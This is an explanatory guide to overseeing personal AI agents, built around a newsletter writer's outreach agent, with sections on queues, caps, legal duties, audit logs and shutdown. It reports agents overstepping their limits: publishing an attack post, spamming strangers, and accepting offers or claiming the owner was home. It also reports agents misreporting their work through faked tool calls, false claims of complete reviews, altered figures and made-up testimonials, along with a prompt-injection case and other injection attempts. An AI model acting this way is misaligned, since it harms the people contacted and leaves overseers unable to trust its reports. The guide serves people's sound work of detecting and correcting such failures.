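Shambaugh plotted the agent's public GitHub activity in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours in and an apology later in the same stretch.

The person running the agent came forward anonymously. AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces the operator's statement along with Shambaugh's analysis. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. After the attack drew criticism, the operator says they told the agent only to "act more professional".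 The agent ran for six more days.

Whether the operator ordered the attack is still in dispute. In the statement, the operator denies ordering it or reading it before publication, but one clause reads like an admission of telling the agent what to say, probably because the word "not" is missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. The speed and style of the writing suggest that software produced it. But nobody can verify who the operator is, and the GitHub record doesn't include private messages, so the operator could have sent an instruction during those first eight hours.

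The agent's identity file, if it is genuine, is another clue. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not standing down appeared.

The operator had followed much of the usual advice about access. The agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. A daily limit on posts wouldn't have protected him either, since one post was enough to harm him. Protecting him required someone to read the post before the agent published it.

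### Christmas thank-you notes

In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, AI agents with their own computers and Gmail accounts pursue a shared goal. On 22 December 2025 the organisers asked ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could that week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

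The agents counted sent emails instead. For each one, they checked that they had clicked the send button, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", and that the Sent folder had grown by one. They had no similar check for whether anyone wanted the email. One thank-you note to an educational charity had "no reply needed" in its subject line, although the email could only count if the charity replied.

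Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct how Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, on Christmas Day. It found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. It then wrote him six paragraphs of thanks. Pike responded publicly that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

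Two other programmers complained to the agents directly. Dan Abramov asked them to tell the whole village that spamming people isn't kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, wrote "Stop." On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first.

The email to Pike is well documented, but the total number of emails is less certain. AI Digest's headline summary refers to hundreds of emails, while its day-by-day account lists 157 "acts" by Christmas Day. A model wrote that account, and the page carries a warning that it may contain errors. The time given for the complaints, 18:10 on Christmas Day, may be one such error, because the agent's log shows its email to van Rossum was sent at 18:28.

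People also disagree about how much harm the emails did. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought they wasted very little of anyone's time, though he acknowledged that people reacted worse than expected. Willison argues that only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time. Binksmith is probably right about how little time was wasted, but that had little to do with Pike's anger.

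An earlier AI Village campaign is more like the writer's outreach. According to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

The charity Heifer International declined to use a tool the agents had built, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the refusal counted as "social proof". Later emails falsely said that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. In a second campaign, to promote a puzzle game, most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first but began inventing things after five to ten. If the writer had read only the first few, she might have approved the rest. Newer models may stay accurate for longer, but she still reads the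 sentences that differ from one email to the next in all fifty.

### When the sender is a consumer product

Chris Boyd, a software engineer, had OpenClaw send him a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, he says, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts (Bloomberg Law, *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). He calls the software "half-baked" (The Star, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, 2026).

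A buyer drove to Matt Robb's building in Toronto with his wife and daughter to pick up a used keyboard that Robb was selling on Facebook Marketplace. When the buyer sent a message from outside, the AI agent Muse replied, "Yep I'm here!" Robb wasn't home and didn't know there was a buyer. Muse had also accepted a lower price, according to *Muse Said He Was Home*, an account of the case on the commentary blog Chatbots Behaving Badly. The messages came from Robb's account and were in the first person, so the buyer had no reason to suspect that software had written them.

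Robb had let Muse send his address, but he says he never authorized it to accept a lower offer or claim he was at home. He also says it gave out the address again after he told it to stop.

Some of Muse's messages may also have gone to the wrong people. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* reports that Meta employees received bank balances that weren't theirs and a message about a childcare request they hadn't made. Meta called these isolated incidents and said that Muse had made up many of the messages. Made-up messages would be less of a privacy problem, but the employees couldn't tell whether a balance was invented or belonged to someone else.

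### A holding queue

The writer's outreach program already shows her each email and sends only the ones she approves. She now adds a holding queue, which keeps approved emails on her laptop until they are sent. Starting on Tuesday, the program sends ten a day for five working days, at ten in the morning, when she is at her desk.

| Check | When it happens | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Approved recipients | Before she sees the email | Mail to people she hasn't chosen |
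| Her approval | Tuesday at ten | A false, rude or pointless email |
| Do-not-contact list | Just before sending | Mail to someone who opted out while the email was waiting |
| Duplicate check | Just before sending | A second email to the same person |
| Daily cap | Just before sending | An eleventh email that day |
| Replies | Before the next ten | More copies of an email that people are complaining about |

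The agent can add an address to the recipient list only if the owner has published it for enquiries, which rules out the GitHub trick used to find Pike. The agent also has to save a link to the page, so she can check that the address wasn't invented.

The duplicate check has to work even after a crash. Claude Opus 4.5 needed several sessions to send the email to Pike because each one ended partway through the job. If a session had ended after the agent clicked "Send" but before it recorded doing so, the next session could have sent the email again. The writer's program therefore marks an email as "sending" before it contacts the mail service and as "sent" afterwards. If it restarts and finds an email marked "sending", it doesn't try that email again until she has checked the Sent folder, so at worst one host gets no email. The program also compares names and shows, since many hosts have more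 than one address, and she manually adds people she has already emailed.

She reads the replies herself. The agent can sort them and suggest answers, but Sonnet 4.5's reading of the Heifer refusal is a good reason not to let the agent decide what a reply means. The program holds the next ten emails until she confirms that she has read the latest replies. If somebody asks her to stop, she adds them to the do-not-contact list. If somebody points out an error, she corrects or deletes every waiting email that contains it.

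Emails can go out of date while they wait to be sent. One approved on Tuesday may praise a host's latest episode but not go out until the following Monday, when there is a newer one. She puts these time-sensitive emails at the front of the queue.

### What a cap can do

If an agent sends $r$ messages an hour and nobody notices a mistake for $t$ hours, the number of people who receive it is

$$N = rt.$$

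At 50 emails an hour, a mistake that starts at six in the evening reaches 700 people by eight the next morning. A cap of 10 emails a day limits that to 10 people if the program counts the emails sent in the previous 24 hours. If the count resets at midnight instead, the mistake reaches 20 people, because ten emails go out before midnight and ten after.

The AI Village agents were slow by comparison. On Christmas morning, Opus sent one email about every fifteen minutes. But a low rate doesn't help much when $t$ is measured in days. Several agents were sending at once, and the campaign had been running for three days before the complaints came to light.

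Spreading the writer's fifty emails over five days also gives people time to complain. Suppose all fifty contain the same mistake, each recipient has a chance $q$ of pointing it out by the next morning, and she stops the queue at the first complaint. The expected number of bad emails sent is

$$10\left[1+(1-q)^{10}+(1-q)^{20}+(1-q)^{30}+(1-q)^{40}\right].$$

If one recipient in ten complains, about 15 emails are sent on average. If only one in fifty does, about 35 are sent, and if nobody reads the replies, all 50 are sent. The lower rate is probably more realistic, because the AI Village account mentions two direct complaints after 157 acts. The agents took the silence of nearly everyone else as a good sign.

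### Who answers for the message

In the Bloomberg Law opinion piece *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), Winston Ma compares an OpenClaw user to a principal in agency law, someone who authorizes another to act and is bound by the result. The comparison is loose because the software isn't a legal person, so anyone with a claim would have to sue the people or companies behind it.

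The main US law on commercial email is the CAN-SPAM Act. It requires accurate sender and subject lines, a clear indication that the message is an advertisement, a valid postal address and a working way to opt out. The sender has ten business days to honour an opt-out. The law also covers email to businesses, and a business that hires somebody else to send its email is still responsible for it. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per email. An offer to a sponsor clearly counts as commercial. A proposal to appear on a podcast may not, but the writer treats both the same way and uses a post office box as her address. Some other countries are stricter. Canada, for example, generally requires consent before the first email.

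The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in effect since October 2024, bans reviews and testimonials from people who don't exist or who never used the product, including ones written by AI. An agent can break this rule without being asked to. In the AI Village's puzzle campaign, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from teachers. A business that used them in its marketing could face penalties.

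Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act sets out transparency duties that began to apply in August 2026. Companies that provide an AI system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write published text on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The amendments of July 2026 gave providers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to generated content but left these two duties in place. If the writer has European readers, the exception for reviewed text gives her another reason to read every post before it goes out.

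California's AB 316 law, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. MJ Rathbun's operator said they didn't know why the agent had attacked Shambaugh, but that wouldn't be a defence by itself in a California court.

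A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar excuse two years earlier. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The decision doesn't bind other courts and concerned a chatbot on a company's own website, but a sponsor who relied on a price in one of the writer's emails could make much the same argument as the customer.

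### Permission from the website

An agent that posts or sends messages on somebody else's website is also subject to that site's rules. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits bots and other unauthorized automation, including any used to send messages, add contacts or post. X allows automated posts through its API but not through scripts that operate the website, and it prohibits unsolicited automated replies and mentions. Reddit requires approval for software that uses its API, and the volunteers who run each community can add their own rules. These policies change often, so the writer should read the current versions before she connects an account.

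Her publishing program posts to X through the official connection. She pastes the LinkedIn version in by hand, which takes a minute. She keeps the agent off Reddit because most communities there dislike promotion from people who never take part.

An agent that breaks a site's terms isn't necessarily hacking it. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, first ruled on this question on 4 August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity over an assistant in its Comet browser that shops on Amazon for users. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity had chosen not to identify the assistant to Amazon, which could otherwise have blocked it. In March, a lower court had temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site.

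The appeals court lifted the ban. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the reasoning. The federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without permission. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends pictures of the screen to Perplexity, which sends back instructions, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the assistant's help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) likewise describes the assistant as the user's tool.

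The same court had ruled the other way in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), it held that a website can withdraw a company's access even if users have willingly given the company their passwords. Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine.

That difference could matter for Muse and Dots, which run on their makers' cloud machines. The court said a company might be liable if its servers contacted the website directly or if it had more control over the agent, but didn't decide such a case. TechRadar reports that Amazon has already banned Muse from shopping on its site.

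The August ruling was preliminary and covered only the federal law and a similar California one. Amazon can still pursue other claims, such as breach of its terms of service. In September the court rejected Amazon's request to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The Indian Express quotes Perplexity defending people's right to choose any AI they want.

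The decision favors companies that make agents more than the people who use them, because if the user is the one accessing the website, the user is also the obvious person to blame for what happens there. The writer is unlikely to face a hacking claim over her own LinkedIn account, but LinkedIn can close it, and she would lose her contacts.

### Whether to say that an agent wrote it

The buyer outside Robb's building shows why disclosure matters. If he had known that software was answering, he might have asked Robb to confirm before driving over. Knowing also helped Shambaugh, who writes that he didn't have to worry that an obsessed human might want to hurt him, because he had already identified the author as an AI agent. He would like agents to be traceable to the people who run them, so that someone's reputation is at stake.

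Disclosure doesn't make an unwanted email welcome, though. The email to Pike named a model as its sender and ended with a notice that he was dealing with an AI system, and he was still furious. The disclosure also led some people to blame the wrong company. Willison saw comments from people outraged at Anthropic, which made the model but had nothing to do with the experiment. A disclosure should therefore name the person responsible, who can act on a complaint.

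Disclosure can also attract attacks. According to a commenter on The Shamblog, once people knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent, some left text on its pages designed to make a model refuse to work, and others tried prompt injection. Hosts may also delete anything with an AI label unread, which might worry a business, but a host who would delete an email because of how it was written has a fair claim to know.

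The best argument against a label is that it can mislead readers when a person has chosen the recipient, checked the facts and approved every word. People have long signed letters that an assistant drafted. An "AI-generated" label would put the writer's emails in the same category as the email to Pike, which no human read before it was sent.

How much a person has done seems a better guide to whether to disclose AI use than who typed the first draft. If an agent sends messages that nobody has read, it should say so at the start of the conversation and name a person to contact. The writer has more choice about disclosure in emails she has approved. She adds one line above her postal address: "I drafted this with an AI assistant and read it before sending." She may lose a few replies, but she avoids an awkward conversation with a host who guesses that she used AI.

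Everything above the line still has to be true. In the AI Village's puzzle campaign, Sonnet 4.5 falsely claimed to have followed one games channel "for years". If a draft says the writer loved a host's last episode, she has to listen to the episode or delete the sentence.

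## Inspecting what the agent has done

Every Sunday the newsletter writer compares her agent's weekly summary with records kept by other software and services. On 14 March, three of the four totals match.

| Work, 8 to 14 March | Agent's summary | Other record | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages read | 280 | 280 in the scheduling software's daily counts | 0 |
| Social posts published | 5 | 5 on her profile | 0 |
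| Outreach emails sent | 50 | 57 in the Sent folder | 7 |
| Advertising money spent | $140 | $140 on the prepaid card | 0 |

The agent didn't mention seven of the emails that went out under the user's name. She has to decide which records to believe before she can find out who received those emails and why.

### Five kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | What it leaves out | Could the agent alter it? |
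|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The model | Most of what the agent did | Yes, because the model composes it |
| Displayed reasoning | The model, though the product may shorten it | Whatever the model didn't put into words or the product cut | Yes, for the same reason |
| Action log | The agent's software | Actions outside the logged tools, and often the reason for an action | Only if it can write to the place where the software stores the log |
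| View or recording of the screen | The machine the agent runs on | Work that opens no window, such as a tool call to a mail service | A live view leaves nothing to alter, but the agent may be able to delete a recording on its own machine |
| Service record | The outside service | Drafts, failed attempts and most reading | Rarely, though it can delete a sent email if its connection permits that |

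The agent's summary needs checking, because the model that did the work also wrote the summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much such summaries cover in 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. The final report mentioned about one action in eleven. A model given only the report and asked to reconstruct the log recovered roughly a fifth of it.

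A summary doesn't need to list all 280 pages. But the writer can't take a detailed summary as a sign of good work, because reports covered about as much of the work in sessions that later needed human correction as in those that didn't. Also, the further the agent had departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan. If that holds for personal agents, a summary is least reliable in the weeks when something unexpected happened.

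Displayed reasoning is often missing or too short to fill the gap. Only 11.5 percent of the coding sessions contained any, and the median length was 40 characters. Even full reasoning is text from the same model and may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

The action log is better evidence, as long as the agent can't write to it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* cites METR's investigation of the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

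A live view of the screen is useful while somebody is watching. A recording of a whole week would last 168 hours, so the writer would watch only the parts that already looked suspicious in another record.

The records that online services keep are the hardest for the agent to influence, but they don't always show who acted. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 products in the 2025 AI Agent Index published stable details by which a website could recognise the agent. Six products presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. A website's record of the writer's account may therefore look the same whether she or her agent was using it.

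Services also lose records. According to an OpenAI incident report, the company moved part of its developer platform to a new service in November 2025 and set one configuration value incorrectly. The new service then dropped audit log events. A separate fault had disrupted monitoring, and OpenAI learned of the problem only when a customer reported it. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026.

### How often agents misstate their work

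In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts. One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a made-up password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after she agreed twice, it reset the email setup on its own machine and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the email still there. Ash had deleted only its own access to the mailbox. The next day it published a post about the episode that included the line "Nuclear options work".

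A researcher asked another agent in the study for every email from the past 12 hours, and it listed six. When the researcher asked it to check again, it listed 18. The team was looking for failures, so these cases can't show how common such mistakes are.

An agent can report success on a job it failed to do, for example by announcing a refund that doesn't exist. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted these "false successes" in simulated customer service conversations. The benchmark had already checked whether the database ended up in the right state in each of 9,876 runs by models from eight families. Advani then looked at the agents' closing messages in the 1,730 runs that had failed.

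| Kind of customer service | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% |

That is about one in ten of all runs for airlines and retail, and one in 270 for telecom. The simulated customer in the telecom tasks could check the result independently, which may explain the difference, but Advani says more such settings are needed to be sure. In a second benchmark of personal tasks such as email and payments, agents reported success in 75.8 percent of the failed runs that Advani analysed. The models in that benchmark were much older, and Advani left out runs in which the agent gave no verdict.

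The newest evidence comes from coding agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on five jobs that each required reviewing a folder of files. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle. The researchers ran each job 20 times per model and compared the final report with the log. They counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file reached the model.

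The agent left at least one file completely unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed to have read everything 52.8 percent of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5 percent of the time, and admitted it 19.6 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 misled the user least often, in 59 percent of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna most often, in 96 percent.

These figures also show that a claim of completeness is unreliable in such a test. A total of 409 runs ended with a false claim to have read everything. Even if all 366 complete runs ended with the same claim, more than half of the claims would be false.

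The false claims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77 percent, but their users knew to look further.

The researchers deliberately made the jobs demanding because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. The writer's morning reading is much less exposed to this behaviour, since a program opens the pages and counts them, but her open-ended podcast search is more like the jobs they tested.

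Agents can also report false results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent running on GPT-5 mini that compared the energy use of small neural networks. The agent reported 596 picojoules for a slimmed-down network, but its saved data showed 1,191.4, the same as for the full network, and none of its code had ever produced the lower figure. It had halved the number while writing the report because it assumed the slimmed-down network would skip half the work.

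Advani's results suggest that other models are not good at finding such errors in the log. The best of five AI judges scored 0.65 on a measure of how well it told false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confident closing language misled the judges. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, a model that checked agents' claims against the log accepted 66 of 99, while a human who read the same logs accepted 36. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

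The writer is better off with simple programs that compare numbers and addresses, since a confident tone makes no difference to them.

### What the products let users see

At the end of 2025, ten of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined showed the agent's reasoning and a detailed record of its actions. Six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls, and twelve had no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reached a limit. Five let users watch critical actions live. The team worked from public documentation and didn't test the products, so some may have recorded more than their makers disclosed. Their index predates Muse and Dots.

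Engadget reports that users can open a Dot's cloud computer at any time. OpenAI's December announcement doesn't mention a way to search or export the list of a Dot's tasks. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes an account data export, which a user can request to check whether it includes the Dot's actions.

A Dot sometimes starts a separate thread in Codex or ChatGPT Work to do a job, so its user may have to look there too. In the coding tests, more files were read when agents had to pass work to helper agents. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report hid the gap in 83 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the model.

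According to Search Engine Journal, a Dot's private notes are harder to inspect, and resetting the Dot to clear them also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. Anyone investigating a mistake should therefore save what they can before resetting it. Ordinary ChatGPT lets users read a summary of what it remembers, but OpenAI says the summary may not include every detail or source.

OpenClaw's memory and daily logs are easy to search and copy, but the agent can edit them. The agent writes the daily logs itself, so they are summaries despite their name. An owner can have another program copy the files every night to a place the agent can't reach.

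Claude Code and the other coding agents in the file-review test left records of every tool call and result, which the researchers used to reconstruct each run. The researchers had to collect the helper agents' records separately. Muse's users depend on what Meta chooses to show them.

A user can test any of these products by asking the agent to save a note, draft an email and look up a fact, then trying a day later to find all three actions, search for them by date and export them. She should also find out how long the record lasts. TimelinesAI's *ChatGPT Agents*, a help page for a messaging product, gives a limit of 1,000 events. With 335 readings, posts and emails a week, the newsletter agent would reach that limit in less than three weeks, so a monthly inspection would miss the earliest actions.

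### Tracing the seven emails

The writer's own programs match emails one by one, using each email's unique code. Comparing only the totals can miss unexplained messages. If seven outreach emails had failed to go out that week, the Sent folder would have contained exactly fifty messages, even though seven of them were unexplained.

*HINTBench* (2026), a test of agent safety, includes the reverse case, in which a mail tool returns an error and the agent tells its user that the email went out. Matching catches that as well, because the email is on the agent's list but not in the Sent folder. (A message in the Sent folder may still have bounced, so she also checks for delivery failures.)

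Fifty of the 57 emails match. The other seven went out within two minutes of each other on Thursday afternoon, four hours after that day's outreach. All seven read "Thank you for getting back to me. I'll send you more details next week," but none of the recipients had ever written to her.

She looks up one of the codes in the outreach program's log on her laptop. The program sent the email under a rule she had added on Tuesday. She was tired of thanking hosts by hand, so she let the program send a fixed text to anyone on the agent's list of people who had replied. She considered these emails acknowledgements, not outreach, so she didn't apply the approval step, the recipient check or the daily cap to them. But the list is in the notes folder, and the agent can add any name to it.

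The next question is how the seven names got there. The agent's software keeps a log with the fields she needs to answer it:

| Field | Entry 4,118 |
|---|---|
| Time | Thursday 11 March, 14:04:12 |
| Trigger | The two o'clock mail check |
| Source of the instruction | Her standing instruction to sort replies; new text in this run: one email from a podcast host |
| Account | The agent's notes folder |
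| Tool call and inputs | Add to the "replied" list, followed by seven addresses |
| Approval | None needed, because her rules allow the agent to save notes |
| Result | Seven addresses added |

A run number and the model version are useful too. The run number connects this entry to the one in which the agent opened the host's email.

The host had written, "I'd love to talk. Please get in touch with the hosts of our seven other shows too," and listed their addresses. The agent apparently treated this suggestion to the writer as an instruction from her, which makes it a prompt injection even though the host meant no harm.

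"Apparently" is necessary because the log shows which texts the model received, not which of them led to the tool call. If the model filled in the source field itself, that entry would be another unverified claim. The writer can test her explanation by repeating the run on a copy with sending turned off, five times with the host's sentence and five times without it. Suppose the agent adds the addresses in four of the five runs with the sentence and in none of the runs without it. If the sentence made no difference, all four would fall among the runs with it only about 2 percent of the time.

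It is less clear whether the agent misled her. "Fifty outreach emails" was literally true, since the other seven were acknowledgements under her own rule. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) argues that a log can show that a report is false, but that calling it dishonest also requires evidence of what the model judged to be true at the time. Without that evidence, the verdict stays "inconclusive". That seems right, but it changes little for the writer, because seven strangers have received a confusing email and the rule that allowed it is still active.

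### Detecting later edits

The trace is reliable only if entry 4,118 is unaltered. If the agent or an intruder could rewrite the log, the entry might now list a different source.

A chain of hashes makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The common function SHA-256 always produces 64 characters, and changing one comma in the text gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a chained log, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

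$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is entry number $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, $\|$ means joining the two texts, and $H$ is the hash function. If somebody changes entry 4,118, its recorded fingerprint and all later ones no longer match the recalculated values. A program can check the whole log in seconds by recalculating the chain.

An intruder who controls the log can recalculate the fingerprints too, so the altered chain will still look valid. The writer therefore has the software send the latest fingerprint and entry number to her laptop every evening. If anyone rewrites an older entry, the recalculated fingerprint won't match the one she saved. She can also use the entry number to tell whether somebody has cut entries off the end, since a shortened chain is still valid. Changes made before the evening copy can escape detection.

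The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, and a faked tool call gets a valid fingerprint too. It can't reveal an action that was never logged, either. If OpenAI's audit log had been a hash chain, it would still have passed verification for the months when events were missing, because the software would have calculated the chain from the events that remained.

For emails, posts and payments, the service's record can expose such a gap. But if an agent reads a private file on its own machine and nothing logs the read, there may be no trace, so the only protection is to keep the file off that machine.

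### What a full log exposes

The details that let the writer trace the seven emails are also private. Her log contains the host's message, the addresses of seven people who never contacted her, and every subscriber complaint she has forwarded to the agent.

Computer History, a feature OpenAI added to its Mac app in August 2026, illustrates how much an activity log can hold, although it records the user's activity and not an agent's. According to Kaspersky's *Dear diary*, the log includes window titles, the names of buttons the user clicks, and text as the user types it, except masked passwords. The raw log goes to OpenAI's servers, which turn it into memory files. The files are stored unencrypted on the Mac, where other programs may be able to read them, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches Computer History To Track App And Browsing Activities* (2026).

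An agent that reads its own log can also be exposed again to malicious instructions recorded there. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which describes an earlier feature based on screen captures, using recorded screen content increases the risk of prompt injection. The writer's agent therefore can't read its own log. If she wants help searching it, she uses an ordinary search program.

She keeps the full text of emails and pages for 90 days, in separate files. The log contains only the fields and a fingerprint of each text, so she can delete an old email without breaking the chain. Somebody could guess a short text, such as an email address, calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, provided she stores the string with the text and deletes both together. Because she keeps the full text for only 90 days, she can't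 investigate a mistake discovered after four months in as much detail.

### A weekly and a monthly routine

The weekly inspection takes ten minutes if nothing is wrong:

| Minutes | What she does |
|---|---|
| 2 | Compares the agent's totals with the page counts, her profile, the Sent folder and the card statement |
| 3 | Reads the list of emails and posts that appear in only one of the two records |
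| 2 | Reads every rule, permission and memory note that changed that week |
| 2 | Picks two log entries at random and looks for their results outside the log |
| 1 | Checks the chain against her saved fingerprints |

Her best chance to stop the seven emails would have been to do the third step on Tuesday, when she wrote the acknowledgement rule. She only found them from the totals three days after they went out, so she now also has the matching program alert her on the same day whenever it finds an email it can't match.

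A Dot or Muse user can do the first step without any programs, because the Sent folder and the card statement don't depend on the company that makes the agent. Matching by hand is slower, but sorting fifty emails by recipient takes a few minutes.

Once a month she spends about an hour on checks that would be excessive every week. She starts with the accounts the agent shouldn't be able to use: her own mailbox, her bank and her subscriber list. She looks for sign-ins she doesn't recognise and connected apps she has forgotten.

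Then she tests the records. She sends an email by hand from the outreach address without giving the matching program any record of it, and the program should report the email as unexplained. She also has the agent save a harmless note and looks for the entry. If either the report or the entry is missing, the records may also have missed activity in earlier weeks that seemed quiet.

Next, a program compares the agent's memory files with last month's copy and shows her every line that differs. She traces each new note to its source and removes any that came from a stranger's suggestion. In the advertising account, she compares the change history with the budget proposals she approved.

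Finally she updates her tally of errors for each kind of action and notes how many actions she checked. For March, she recorded seven errors in eleven acknowledgement emails, because the program thanked seven people who had not written to her.

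## Stopping the agent, undoing its work and changing its authority

By Sunday evening the newsletter writer knows why seven strangers received a thank-you email, but the rule behind it is still active. The agent only added names to a list, and the outreach program on her laptop sent the emails. If she switched off the agent, the program would still thank anyone on the list who hadn't had an email yet.

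### What to do first

When something goes wrong, she works through six steps:

1. Halt the running process. She uses the product's stop control or shuts down the agent's software, and she closes her own outreach and publishing programs. If she rents the machine, she doesn't delete it, because the logs may be on it.
2. Revoke the agent's account connections from the service's side. Most mail, social and advertising services have a settings page that lists outside software with access. Removing the agent there works even if it is still running.
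3. Cancel scheduled and queued work. Otherwise the scheduler will start the agent again at seven, and the outreach program will send the next ten emails when she reopens it.
4. Save the logs, with copies of the agent's memory and the services' own records.
5. Change every password and key that the agent could have exposed, using a different device. A new password doesn't always end old sessions, so she also signs out everywhere.
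6. Examine the memory for false notes and planted instructions.

She changes the passwords after cutting the connections because anyone who can still read a mailbox can also read the reset emails that arrive there. The memory can wait because a false note has no effect while no agent is running to read it. The order can change, though. If the process doesn't stop within a minute, she goes straight to cutting the connections, and if money is leaving an account, she freezes the card first.

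There is still little official guidance on shutting an agent down permanently. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, leaves the retirement of agents to future work. It lists what retirement should include, which is revoking credentials, ending background tasks and helper agents, deleting or exporting data, and preserving evidence.

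The seven emails don't require all six steps. Nothing suggests that anyone has her passwords, so she closes the outreach program, deletes the acknowledgement rule and saves the logs. She also rehearses the full procedure once and times it, because a faulty script that deletes two emails a second would delete 480 in the four minutes she might need to find the right settings page.

### Why typing "stop" may not work

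A chat message telling the agent to stop often works, but the model can't act on it until the runtime passes it on. Many runtimes do that between steps. If the current step is a program that empties a folder, the program can finish before the model receives the message.

A message telling the agent to stop is only an instruction, so it works only if the model follows it. Summer Yue's messages, for example, didn't stop OpenClaw. The model may also interpret "stop" too narrowly and abandon one email but continue the campaign.

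A message also reaches only the conversation where the user types it. Helper agents in other threads may never receive it, and the next scheduled run may start without it.

Pausing an agent can leave some of its work running. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users can pause a Dot at any time, but according to Tom's Guide, they may have to stop separately scheduled tasks, and any work the Dot has handed to ChatGPT Work or Codex, one by one. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* describes a "Scheduled" page in ChatGPT where users can pause or delete active tasks. Engadget reports that in December OpenAI also announced an activity view where users can stop a Dot's tasks. After pausing a Dot, users should check both the "Scheduled" page and the activity view for work that is still running.

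### What stays after disconnection

Disconnecting a mailbox prevents the next reading but leaves the notes from earlier ones.

Dots worked this way at their launch in September 2026, as Search Engine Journal reported, and the new task controls in December didn't change it. Each control clears something different:

| What the user does | What it ends or clears | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses the Dot | The Dot's own work | Scheduled tasks, work in ChatGPT Work or Codex |
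| Disconnects an app | New access through that connection | The Dot's memories, ChatGPT's chats and files, other connected accounts |
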